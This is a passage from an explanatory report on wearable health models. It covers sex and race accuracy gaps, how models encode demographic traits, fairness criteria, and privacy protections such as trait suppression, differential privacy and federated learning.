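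They also tried three corrections. Reweighting shows the model more examples from the smaller group. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group has the larger error. Adversarial training penalises the model if a second network can predict a person's sex from the model's internal features. The table gives errors and gaps in beats per minute. Each is a median over repeated runs, so the gap does not always equal the difference between the two errors.

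| Fine-tuned on → tested on | Men's error | Women's error | Gap | Gap, reweighting | Gap, GroupDRO | Gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist → phone | 20.6 | 17.9 | 2.36 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Wrist → hospital | 24.3 | 25.0 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Phone → wrist | 21.4 | 14.4 | 6.99 | 6.86 | 7.12 | 7.15 |
| Phone → hospital | 24.2 | 25.1 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| Hospital → phone | 16.2 | 21.1 | 4.93 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 4.85 |
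| Hospital → wrist | 38.6 | 31.9 | 6.75 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 8.01 |

Panchumarthi and colleagues write that the corrections consistently reduced the gap, but in their own figures it grew in 11 of the 18 comparisons, sometimes by a trivial amount. One of the clearest reductions came when they fine-tuned on hospital data and tested on phones. GroupDRO cut the gap between men's and women's error from 4.93 to 2.03 beats, but error rose for both, from 16 to 36 beats for men and from 21 to 38 for women.

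They also conclude that fine-tuning can widen the gap, but this is hard to judge because they don't report the gap beforehand. The model's errors before fine-tuning were 78 to 94 beats, about what a model would get by always answering zero. The results do show that the choice of data matters. A model fine-tuned and tested on wrist data had a gap of only 0.49 beats, compared with about 7 after fine-tuning on phone or hospital data.

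Even the gap of 7 beats per minute may arise because men's heart rates varied more than women's in the wrist dataset, rather than because the model measured men worse. If heart rates follow a bell curve, always guessing the middle value would be off by about 22 beats for men and 14 for women, almost exactly the errors of the model fine-tuned on phone data. The wrist dataset also comes from only 15 people, so a few unusual men could produce a large gap.

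### Auditing without knowing who is who

An auditor can find gaps like these only by knowing which group each person belongs to. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and the regulation lists ethnic origin as a special category of data. A fitness app doesn't need a customer's ethnicity to count steps. A company that never collects ethnicity protects its customers from misuse of that information, but it also cannot tell whether its illness alerts fail more often for some ethnic groups.

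Researchers face the same conflict. Schuetz and colleagues merged skin types into three levels and combined some ethnic categories before releasing their data, to make participants harder to re-identify. But if types V and VI are merged, a sensor fault that affects only type VI becomes harder to find. Panchumarthi and colleagues examined only sex, partly because all three of their datasets recorded it. Their corrections also need data on participants' sex, because reweighting a group requires knowing who is in it.

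One way to measure accuracy gaps without demographic records is to infer the missing traits. American regulators have estimated borrowers' race from surnames and neighbourhoods, because the law generally forbids lenders to ask about race except for mortgages. A smartwatch maker could infer sex from the pulse with very few mistakes. For smaller groups and less reliable inferences, mistakes can hide much of the accuracy gap.

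Suppose 10% of customers belong to group B and the rest to group A, the watch's error is 8 beats for group B and 4 for group A, and a model assigns 90% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 customers, the model correctly assigns 90 of the 100 people in group B, but it also assigns 90 of the 900 people in group A to group B. The average error is 6 beats in the inferred group B and about 4.05 in the inferred group A, so the auditor sees a gap of about 2 beats instead of 4.

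This example assumes that the model's errors are random. If dark skin weakens the pulse signal, a model that infers ethnicity from that signal may misclassify the same people whose heart rate the watch measures inaccurately. The audit could then miss the watch's lower accuracy for people with dark skin, because some of them would be counted in the wrong group.

If the company infers ethnicity, it also creates the sensitive data it avoided collecting, and does so without asking the people concerned. The EU bans inferring race from biometric data but exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. That exemption might cover an audit, but it would not cover adding the result to a customer's profile.

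A company can avoid most of this by paying volunteers to take part in a separate test. The volunteers would state their sex, age and ethnicity, have their skin tone measured, and wear the watch alongside a chest strap. The company would need no demographic data about its other customers. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, about 400 volunteers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one beat per minute between groups. Checking a narrower group separately, such as older Black women, would require about 400 volunteers from that group. Volunteers might also wear their watches more carefully than customers do.

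## How models use age, sex or race without being given them

Suppose a health insurer gives a discount to customers whose watches record at least 2,000 kilocalories of active energy a week. Active energy is the watch's estimate of the calories the wearer burned by moving. The insurer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers, and it pays the same amount in claims for each group. 600 of the men reach the target, but only 400 of the women do.

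Body weight could explain part of the difference. Running burns roughly one kilocalorie per kilogram per kilometre, so an 85 kg man who runs 25 km a week burns about 2,125 kilocalories. A 70 kg woman who runs the same distance burns about 1,750, so he gets the discount and she doesn't. Active energy is acting as a proxy, a variable that stands in for a trait (here, sex) because the two are correlated.

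If somebody complains, the insurer may delete the sex column from its database. But 600 men and 400 women will still qualify, because the rule never used that column.

Replacing the rule with a machine-learning model might not help. Active energy is one of the 27 inputs to the behaviour model that Erturk and colleagues built at Apple, and a simple probe can predict sex from that model's embeddings almost perfectly. A model trained on past decisions that favoured men could learn to use the same inputs to favour them again. The insurer could delete active energy too, but step length, walking speed and VO2max also differ between men and women on average. If it deleted every input correlated with sex, it would have little left to measure exercise with.

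### Encoding a trait and using it

A successful probe shows that an embedding encodes sex, but a decision based on that embedding may not depend on sex. Suppose a model compresses a week of each person's data into two numbers, and a final layer uses them to decide whom to warn about an illness.

| Person | First number | Second number | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
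| Ill man | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Healthy woman | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Ill woman | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

A probe that subtracts the second number from the first identifies everyone's sex correctly. If the final layer warns people whose two numbers add up to more than 5, it finds both ill people and treats the sexes alike. If it warns people whose first number is above 2, it warns both men and neither woman. The embedding and the probe's perfect score are the same in both cases, so the probe cannot show which rule the model uses.

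Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with real data in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Other researchers had predicted patients' race from the embeddings of a disease detection model and warned that such models might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to four networks. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

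| Network that produced the embeddings | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to find disease in all patients' X-rays | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to find disease in white patients' X-rays only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The third network had never seen an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to recognise race in one. The probe learned to do so from general-purpose features that happen to be useful for the task. Even a network with random weights preserves enough of the image for a probe to beat chance. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a trait.

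A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with the right baseline. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026), which examines embeddings from systems that recognise people by their behaviour, fits four kinds of classifier and reports the best one. It compares the result with 50% for yes-or-no traits, and with the accuracy of always guessing the most common category for traits with more categories. The second baseline matters for race in wearable data, because a probe that labelled everyone in Apple's training data white would be right 79% of the time.

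### Tests of use

One way to test whether a model uses a trait such as race is to match the groups in other relevant respects and check whether the model still treats them differently. Glocker and colleagues' disease model wrongly cleared 23% of abnormal X-rays from Black patients and 20% of those from white patients. But the Black patients were several years younger on average, and the two groups had different rates of disease. When the researchers resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease, both error rates were 20%.

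The same resampling did not narrow the gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The model detected 77% of cases in white patients and 71% in Black patients before resampling, and 78% and 72% after it. A remaining gap like this is a reason to suspect that the model uses race, but it isn't proof. If doctors had mislabelled more of the Black patients' X-rays, resampling could not have corrected that.

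Researchers can also change the trait and see whether the output changes. In the two-number example, adding 2 to a woman's first number and subtracting 2 from her second gives her a man's embedding. This changes the second rule's output but not the first's, because the sum stays the same. A watchmaker whose calorie formula includes sex could process one week of real sensor readings twice, with the wearer registered first as a woman and then as a man, and compare the model's outputs. This would detect any use of the registered sex, but not of sex inferred from the readings, because the same body produced them both times.

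In a removal test, researchers erase the trait from the embeddings and check whether the model's decisions change. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applied LEACE to chest X-ray embeddings. This method gives every group the same average embedding, so a linear probe can do no better than guessing. More complex probes still recovered some demographic information, so a more complex final layer might have used it too.

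Removing a trait can also remove information that a model needs. Only women become pregnant, so erasing sex from wearable embeddings would probably erase some signs of pregnancy too. If a pregnancy model then performed worse, that would not show that it had treated women unfairly.

### What is known about wearable models

As of December 2026, no known published study has directly tested whether a wearable model's health predictions use sex or race. FairTune came fairly close by using adversarial training to penalise a heart-rate model for encoding sex. The gap between men's and women's errors shrank clearly in only one of six comparisons. This suggests the gap mostly had other causes, but the experiment was not designed to settle the question.

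The evidence for age is better, though indirect. Abbaspourazad and colleagues argued in 2023 that their pulse model was not simply using demographics and heart rate as a "shortcut" to predict illness, because it almost always outperformed a baseline given both. That argument is good for antidepressants and smoking, where the model beat the baseline by a wide margin. But beating the baseline only shows that the model has some further information, and it could still be relying heavily on age.

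As with cancer, the pulse model barely improved on the baseline for several conditions that become common in old age. It scored 0.733 against 0.729 for hearing loss, 0.785 against 0.782 for arthritis, and 0.801 against 0.795 for urinary incontinence. Apple's later breakdown of heart failure by age group also suggests that the behaviour model relied partly on age.

### Whether these signals reveal race

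Apple's two studies report probes for age and sex but none for race or ethnicity. A probe for race would probably work to some extent on PPG, because melanin weakens the optical signal. It might work only modestly, because Apple's researchers rescaled each optical channel within each minute, which removes the overall brightness of the returning light. A weaker pulse would still have more noise relative to its size.

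Hospital data offer some guidance. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, trained models to tell Black and white patients apart using their first 24 hours of readings in American intensive care. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The table gives one model's results with different inputs.

| Inputs | AUC |
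|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen | 0.74 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen from a pulse oximeter | 0.72 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen from a tube in an artery | 0.60 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
| How often staff took the readings | 0.57 |

Most of the information came from the pulse oximeter, and skin colour can distort its readings. The same measurement taken inside an artery provided much less. Without oxygen readings, the models had an AUC of 0.64, which typically means classifying about 60 people in 100 correctly in an evenly split group. Accuracy could be higher or lower with data from a watch, because these people were very ill and under constant observation, and the models received summary figures, not pulse waveforms.

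Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight* describes a model that its researchers developed from about 10 million hospital ECGs. The model could tell whether a healthy person identified as Black or white more than 86% of the time. The patterns it relied on looked similar in the two groups at birth and diverged as people grew older, which points to living conditions more than genes. The model also mistook white people for Black more often if they had low incomes. These results may not carry over to watches, which record an ECG from one angle, while a standard hospital ECG combines twelve.

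A model can also predict race by detecting something else that differs between the groups. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models on ultrasound videos of the heart and varied how closely race was tied to sex or age in the data. In one version, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the strength of the link. The AUCs for sex and age hardly changed when the researchers varied the racial mix instead. King's College London describes a model that predicted race in heart scans from fat under the skin and image distortions, while the heart itself showed few differences.

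Wearables may therefore reveal race, but a probe that worked in one group might fail in another with a different mix of ages, incomes or devices. A successful probe also doesn't mean that health predictions are biased, as *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* points out about the ECG findings. In *A Review of Racial Differences and Disparities in ECG*, Zheng, Ani and colleagues (2025) cite a study of 97,829 patients in which racial differences in ECGs did not affect a model's ability to detect a weakly pumping heart. They also cite a study in which a heart-failure model did worse for Black patients aged 40 or under than for other patients of that age.

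### Three definitions of fairness

Whether the insurer's discount is fair depends partly on who deserves it. Suppose half the men and half the women turn out to have low claims that year. With the single target of 2,000 kilocalories, 350 of the 500 men with low claims get the discount, as do 250 of the other 500 men. Among women, 250 of the 500 with low claims and 150 of the other 500 get it.

Let D = 1 mean that a customer gets the discount and Y = 1 that the customer has low claims, and let A be the customer's sex, *m* or *w*. Computer scientists commonly use three criteria:

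- Demographic parity requires equal shares of each group to get the discount: P(D = 1 | A = m) = P(D = 1 | A = w).
- Equalised odds requires those shares to be equal among people with the same outcome: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = m) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = w), both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If S is the predicted probability of low claims, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = m) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = w) = s.

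The insurer's rule gives a yes or a no rather than a probability, so the nearest equivalent of checking calibration is to compare what share of the customers who get the discount in each group have low claims.

The insurer could instead set separate targets, a higher one for men and a lower one for women, so that half of each group qualifies.

| | One target, men | One target, women | Separate targets, men | Separate targets, women |
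|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the discount | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Low-claim customers who get it | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Other customers who get it | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Discounted customers with low claims | 58% | 62.5% | 60% | 60% |

The single target fails all three tests. The women who get the discount are better risks than the men who do, because the target was harder for women to reach. Separate targets pass all three, but the insurer can apply them only if it knows or infers each customer's sex. Equalising the discounts this way uses sex openly, which may be illegal where insurers must not price by sex, as in the EU.

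Dividing active energy by body weight might avoid the problem. It gives 25 kilocalories per kilogram for both of the runners who ran together, so a target based on this measure would treat them alike without anyone recording their sex. It would help only to the extent that weight explains the gap.

Separate targets could satisfy all three criteria because equal shares of men and women had low claims. Suppose instead that 600 of the 1,000 women have low claims, while the men's figure stays at 500. If the insurer keeps equalised odds, with 60% of low-claim customers and 40% of the others getting the discount, 360 + 160 = 520 women qualify. Of those women, 69% have low claims, compared with 60% of the men who qualify. The formula shows why:

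share of discounted customers with low claims = p·t ÷ (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of the group with low claims, t is the share of low-claim customers who get the discount, and f is the share of high-claim customers who get it. If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must also differ, unless no high-claim customers get the discount (f = 0) or no low-claim customers do (t = 0).

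In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version for scores, and Chouldechova independently proved a closely related result. When base rates differ between two groups, a score cannot be calibrated in both and also have balanced errors unless it predicts perfectly. Further training cannot remove this conflict, so whoever runs the model has to decide which kind of inequality to accept.

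### Whether age and sex belong in health models

Age and sex are medically informative. Zheng and colleagues explain that oestrogen tends to lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover in each beat, and that testosterone may shorten it. An interval that is normal for a woman may therefore be a warning sign in a man. Morcillo, Munroe and colleagues, in *Disentanglement of Demographic and Genetic Factors on the ECG Morphology*, aim to separate such effects from the rest of an ECG embedding, so that a model does not classify normal variation as disease. To make this kind of correction, a model must be given people's age and sex or infer them.

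Withholding the two facts may also achieve little if the model can infer them anyway. If researchers supply them, they can at least measure what the pulse or movement data adds.

The argument against using a demographic trait is that it can be a proxy for how society treats a group. When a group's illnesses go undiagnosed, for example, a model can learn to give that group lower scores. Velichkovska and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an American algorithm that used the predicted cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, so the algorithm referred only half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. The scores could be badly wrong about illness even if they were well calibrated for cost.

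Race is the most disputed of the three traits. Zheng and colleagues favour separate ECG norms for racial groups because doctors sometimes mistake a harmless pattern that is more common in African Americans for a heart attack and perform unnecessary procedures. They also concede that race is an imperfect marker for genetic, environmental and social factors. Sartor, Raimo and colleagues also describe race as a proxy for such factors in *Race and Ethnicity in ECG-Based Arrhythmia Detection*, and call for research to identify which ones matter.

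A correction for race can do harm when it is wrong about an individual. Until 2021, a widely used formula for kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, which made some of them appear too healthy for a transplant list. Mass General Brigham favours replacing race with an index of social deprivation when predicting heart disease. The American Heart Association's 2023 risk equations take this approach. They include age and sex but not race, and a deprivation index is an optional input.

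The same division seems reasonable for wearables. Hormones and ageing affect the heart directly, whereas race often stands in for something researchers can measure, such as skin tone in the case of optical sensors. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest using race to check models for bias, since hospitals cannot stop using vital signs just because they contain information about race.

The purpose of the prediction also matters. A heart-disease warning that takes age into account helps an older wearer decide whether to see a doctor. If an insurer uses the same prediction to set premiums, the wearer pays more for being old, even if the model is accurate.

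## Ways to limit what the data reveal

Wearers need protection from the company that analyses their recordings and from anyone it passes them to. Volunteers whose recordings the company used to train its model need protection from anyone who gets hold of the model. Many techniques help only one of these groups, and almost all of them make the data or the model less useful.

### Sharing less

The simplest protection is to send less data. It protects the wearer from every recipient, including one who breaks promises.

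Schuetz and colleagues found that switching from minute-by-minute data to hourly totals nearly halved LSM-2's skill at predicting age and sex. It also cut the model's overall score across the 32 OpenMHC outcomes from 16.6% to 4.5%. Most of those outcomes concern health, sleep and well-being, so hourly totals would also make the data much less useful to a health app.

Hourly data can still reveal a lot. Erturk and colleagues used Apple's behaviour model, which takes in data no finer than hourly, to estimate age to within four years on average, helped by inputs that already depend on age. Apple had dozens of times as much training data as the Stanford team. A company with that much data may learn from hourly totals what one with less data could learn only from minute-by-minute readings.

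Wearers can also withhold entire types of measurement. For example, participants in the Stanford study could share their steps but not their heart rate. This works best when the recipient gets processed measurements, such as step counts, because raw accelerometer readings from a still wrist also contain the pulse.

Compressing an embedding can remove some traits and leave others. Spathis and colleagues used principal component analysis to rewrite each embedding as a list of components, starting with those on which people differ most, and then dropped the last ones. The table shows the AUC for the version of Step2Heart that received the resting heart rate, first with components covering 99.9% of the variation between people, then with those covering 90%.

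| Trait | 99.9% kept | 90% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.934 | 0.762 |
| Height | 0.813 | 0.703 |
| Weight | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| Age | 0.676 | 0.611 |
| BMI | 0.694 | 0.647 |
| Energy expenditure | 0.797 | 0.782 |
| VO2max | 0.682 | 0.683 |

An app that needs only energy expenditure and fitness could therefore send the shorter embedding and reveal less about the wearer's sex. However, the researchers compressed the embeddings to prevent overfitting and did not test the method against an attacker. The shorter embedding still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.76, far above chance. In the version without the resting heart rate, compression reduced the score for VO2max from 0.645 to 0.586. A recipient who has the original movement data can also compute the full embedding again.

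Rounding the readings may protect privacy less than one would expect. Chen and Seita (2026), in *TIBECG*, altered single channels of 6,386 hospital ECGs, then measured how well a recipient could infer sex and age and how well a fixed model could still assign nine diagnoses. Rounding each reading to one of 64 levels barely affected the inferences or the diagnoses. With 8 levels, sex became harder to infer, but the diagnostic score fell by about a quarter.

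Their own method compresses a recording to far fewer points in time and then reconstructs it. When it preserved at least 95% of the diagnostic score, the typical AUC for sex fell only from 0.79 to 0.74, and the average age error rose from 11.1 to 12.0 years. Even these privacy gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best setting for each channel from the same test results. Taking fewer samples per second usually hid both traits better but reduced diagnostic accuracy more.

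### Suppressing a chosen trait

Suppression alters data or embeddings to make a chosen trait harder to infer while keeping the other information useful. It protects the wearer from recipients who get only the altered version.

Adversarial training, which FairTune also used, penalises a network when a second one, the adversary, can infer the trait. The first network minimises:

loss = task error − λ × adversary's error

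A larger λ gives more weight to privacy.

Another approach removes the directions in the embedding along which the trait varies. In the earlier example of four people with two-number embeddings, the difference between the numbers revealed sex and their sum revealed illness. Replacing both numbers with their average gives 2 and 2 for the two healthy people and 3 and 3 for the two ill ones, which hides sex but still reveals illness. But if the illness had raised the first number by one and lowered the second by one, all four people would get 2 and 2, and the illness would be hidden too.

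Researchers can also penalise statistical dependence between the embedding and the trait. One measure of this dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), is based on comparing pairs of people to see whether those with similar embeddings share the trait more often than expected by chance. Training pushes the HSIC towards zero without relying on any one adversary.

The August 2026 audit *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* tested all three approaches on 9 datasets and 11 models that authenticate people by their gait, typing, voice or eye movements. The audit also tested the Protected Attribute Suppression System, which is designed to hide a trait while preserving the distances between embeddings. The table shows results for a gait model tested on 53 people and a typing model that also uses motion data. The authentication error is the error rate at the threshold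 where the model rejects owners as often as it accepts strangers. A result of 50% is no better than chance for either authentication or sex.

| Suppression method | Gait: sex inferred | Gait: authentication error | Typing: sex inferred | Typing: authentication error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 0.62% | 63.5% | 12.24% |
| Removing directions | 63.8% | 0.12% | 55.4% | 44.71% |
| Penalising dependence | 58.0% | 0.69% | 52.0% | 34.95% |
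| Adversarial training | 62.0% | 1.39% | 53.4% | 13.01% |
| Preserving distances | 73.6% | 3.28% | 56.9% | 12.25% |

Removing directions made the typing model almost useless for authentication, but adversarial training hid sex slightly better in the same model and raised the error by less than one percentage point. Much of the damage therefore came from the method, not from an unavoidable conflict between hiding sex and recognizing the typist. The audit instead attributes such failures to entanglement, meaning that the timing and pressure of someone's typing reflect both their identity and their body, so removing information about one damages information about the other.

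The amount of leakage also does not predict how hard it is to remove. One voice model revealed sex 86.1% of the time, more than any gait or typing model, but adversarial training cut this to 52.1% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Across all the gait tests, sex became easier to infer after suppression in 18 of 40 cases. Many of the increases were small or started near chance, and the groups were small enough for luck to affect the results. In an eye-movement model tested on 96 people, however, preserving distances raised the figure from 56.9% to 79.2%. Reshaping an embedding may put a trait into a form that a simple probe can detect more easily. A company would need to test suppression on its own model before relying on it.

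*NeuroPriv* (2026) reported more encouraging results for brain-wave headsets. Adversarial training lowered the balanced accuracy of inferring sex from 0.858 to 0.563 and of inferring age from 0.789 to 0.467, while accuracy on the intended task fell only from 0.788 to 0.781. An attacker could still identify the right person 21% of the time, about seven times the rate of random guessing.

### When the attacker trains a new classifier

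An attacker may succeed where a defender's probe failed by using a more complex classifier, more training examples or many recordings of the same person. Suppose a probe infers sex correctly from 55% of single minutes. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 401 minutes would be right about 98% of the time. In practice, errors on different minutes from the same person are partly correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, a score near 50% on short recordings is weak evidence that sex can't be inferred from a year of recordings.

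Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, showed how misleading a defender's own test can be. They applied six adversarially trained defences to phone motion data, aiming to hide sex and identity while keeping activities such as walking recognisable. They scored inference on a scale where 0 meant doing no better than always guessing the most common answer and 100 meant doing as well as on unaltered data. The adversaries used in training scored between 0 and 18 for sex. For each finished defence, the researchers then trained a new classifier on labelled recordings that the defence had altered. These classifiers scored between 56 and 66 for sex.

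This attack requires no knowledge of how the defence works. If an app includes the defence, an attacker can feed it recordings from people whose sex is known and collect the output. Other published results need the same check. *PrivDiffuser* (2024), for example, reports that generative models cut the accuracy of sex inference on this motion dataset from 93.5% to between 49% and 53%, but this is reassuring only to the extent that it holds against a classifier trained on the altered recordings.

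Suppressing a trait more strongly does not always fix the problem. Stronger censoring did not help in the experiments of *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), which also presents a way to transform censored embeddings that makes traits easier to infer again.

Chen and colleagues' method, which uses no adversary, replaces each recording with one of 4,096 real recordings. It chooses the replacement at random, with probabilities that favour the same activity but reveal nothing about sex or identity. A newly trained classifier then scored 0 for both private traits, while activity recognition kept a score of 98. The motion dataset covers only 24 people, so the method still needs to be tested on a large and varied group.

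It also has a limit that no cleverer network can remove. For altered data X′, a useful trait U and a private trait S, the researchers prove that:

I(X′; U) ≤ I(X′; S) + H(U | S)

I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H(U | S) is the uncertainty about U that remains once S is known. If the altered data reveals nothing about S, the first term on the right is zero, so the data can reveal at most H(U | S) about U. Hiding sex makes the data only slightly less useful for distinguishing walking from sitting. The loss is greater for estimating VO2max, which differs between men and women on average.

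Some proposals let wearers decide what to hide. *CFD-HAR* (2026) gives each trait an adjustable privacy weight, and *Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* (2024) lets users choose how much detail about their activities to share. A list of traits to hide protects only against inferences someone has anticipated. According to *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, no known technique can censor a trait that the training data does not represent.

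### Differential privacy for the people in the training data

Differential privacy offers something that a failed probe cannot: a mathematical limit that holds against any attacker, including one with methods nobody has invented yet. A computation M, such as training a model, is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. In other words, adding or removing one record can hardly change how likely any result is. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

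Suppose δ is zero and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record was in the training data. With ε = 0.1, seeing the finished model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. The maximum is 73% with ε = 1 and 99.3% with ε = 5.

The usual training method is DP-SGD, described in *Gradient Transformer* (2026). At each step, the software works out how each example would change the model and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds random noise. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, and the software tracks the total privacy loss. Further analysis of the finished model cannot weaken the guarantee, a property that *DataGuard* (2026) calls robustness to post-processing.

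The noise can make a model much less accurate. Fracarolli, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks*, trained models to forecast the condition of intensive-care patients. Without protection, a simple attack flagged 66% of the patients in the training data and 19% of the others. With DP-SGD, it flagged about 65% of each group, so a flag no longer indicated whether a patient was in the training data, but the forecasting error rose by 47%. Training on artificial embeddings as well as real ones left the error unchanged and cut the ratio between the two flag rates from 3.5 to 1.4, though it doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

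On wearable motion data, *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (2026) achieved an F1 score of 0.870, where 1 would mean finding every fall without a false alarm. Its ε was 35, and since e³⁵ is more than a quadrillion, the differential privacy guarantee puts no practical limit on what an attacker could learn. Such a model may still resist the attacks that researchers have tried.

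A differential privacy guarantee that applies to a single record gives weaker protection to someone who contributed many records. A typical participant in Apple's pulse data contributed about 140 recordings. If a model trained on them had an ε of 0.1 per recording, the basic guarantee for all 140 would have an ε of 14. *PrivMedChat* (2026) explains that protecting all of one patient's data generally requires more noise or fewer training steps.

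Another option is to discard data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) kept only the latest ECG from each patient, which reduced one training set from 475,512 recordings to 146,332. The study also had to shrink the network from 14 million parameters to 1.9 million because computing power was limited.

DP-SGD protects the volunteers from anyone who obtains the model, but not the customers whose recordings a company later feeds into it.

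### Adding noise to the wearer's own data

Local differential privacy does protect the wearer from the recipient, because the device adds the noise before sending anything. The formula is the same, except that D and D′ are now any two records the wearer might have sent, which is a much stricter requirement.

Suppose an app collects weekly step totals, capped at 100,000. With ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 100,000 steps to each person's total. This makes any one total useless to an insurer trying to profile the wearer, but also to the wearer's fitness coach. Over a million people, the noise largely cancels out, and the average is typically off by about 140 steps. Local noise therefore suits a public-health agency that wants to know how active a city is, but not an app that advises individuals.

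*C-AAE* (2025) tested such noise on motion recordings from 24 people. The noise reduced accuracy at identifying people to chance only at ε = 0.1, and at that setting accuracy at recognising their activities fell to about 23%.

Watches also have little computing power or battery to spare. According to *E-MagDiP* (2026), differential privacy has been used to collect such data from groups of people only in smartphone-based systems. The paper describes Serandip, an attempt to save power by changing the settings of accelerometers and other sensors so that their own electronic noise provides the protection. The same idea did not work reliably on a brain-wave headset because its sensors were not noisy enough.

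### Keeping the data on the device

If the model runs on the watch or phone, the recordings don't have to leave the device. This protects the wearer from the company, from hackers who break into its servers and from anyone who demands its files. Apple's research suggests that a small network may be enough for many inferences. However, the company has to put its model on every customer's device, which a firm that sells access to its model may refuse to do.

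Any data the device sends can still reveal personal traits. When Chen and Seita gave an attacker only the nine diagnostic scores instead of the ECG, the AUC for predicting sex was still 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the full recording. The average error in predicting age rose from 11.1 to 13.9 years. Some diagnoses are more common in men or in older people, so even a diagnostic result alone can hint at a person's sex or age.

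Designers can choose how much data leaves the device. In *Privacy and transparency in learning systems for healthcare* (Jourdan, 2021), the phone extracts the features needed to recognise activities and uploads only those. *A-GE* (2026) describes an age check based on motion readings, so users don't have to show an identity document or their face. The readings can also be used to infer sex, which the check does not need, although predictions of handedness were close to chance. A device that ran the whole check itself could send only the yes-or-no result.

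Processing sensor data on the phone does not stop an app from inferring health traits. The app could detect a pregnancy from the readings without uploading any of them, then show pram adverts that a partner using the phone would also see.

Federated learning trains a shared model while keeping recordings local. Each phone or hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the updated weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A central server averages them in proportion to how much data each copy was trained on. If one hospital has 300 recordings and gets 0.2 for a weight, and another has 100 and gets 0.6, the new value is (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) ÷ 400 = 0.3. The server then sends out the new model, and the process repeats.

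The people who supply training data benefit because the server never receives their recordings, but the updates and the finished model can both leak information about them. Jourdan tried to limit this by keeping some layers of each participant's network private. Other researchers add noise to the updates, as in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026). Its privacy guarantee applies to each ECG recording separately, across 50 rounds of training. Every round adds to the total ε. Under the simplest rule, which sums the values from each round, 50 rounds at 0.1 each would give a total of 5.

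Federated training, like DP-SGD, does not protect a customer's privacy if the company later uploads her recordings and runs the model on them. The model would also need to run on her device.

### Threats that remain

None of these techniques helps when the recipient is entitled to the raw data. An employer's fitness scheme, a watchmaker that needs the recordings to provide its service, or a court with a valid order can train any model it likes to infer traits from them.

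Suppression also fails when the recipient legitimately needs the trait. A cardiologist may need a patient's age and sex to interpret an ECG, and altering the recording can't keep them available to the cardiologist while stopping the clinic's owner from using them for marketing.

Making an inference less accurate may not stop anyone from acting on it. An advertiser can profit from a pregnancy model even if most of the women it flags aren't pregnant, and the model's inaccuracy doesn't help the women flagged by mistake.

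Protections added to a dataset later do not change the copies people already have, so they can run each new model on those recordings. Only laws and contracts can still limit how they use them. Everyone who downloads OpenMHC must accept an agreement that prohibits commercial use and sharing the data, but someone who broke the agreement would still have the minute-by-minute records.
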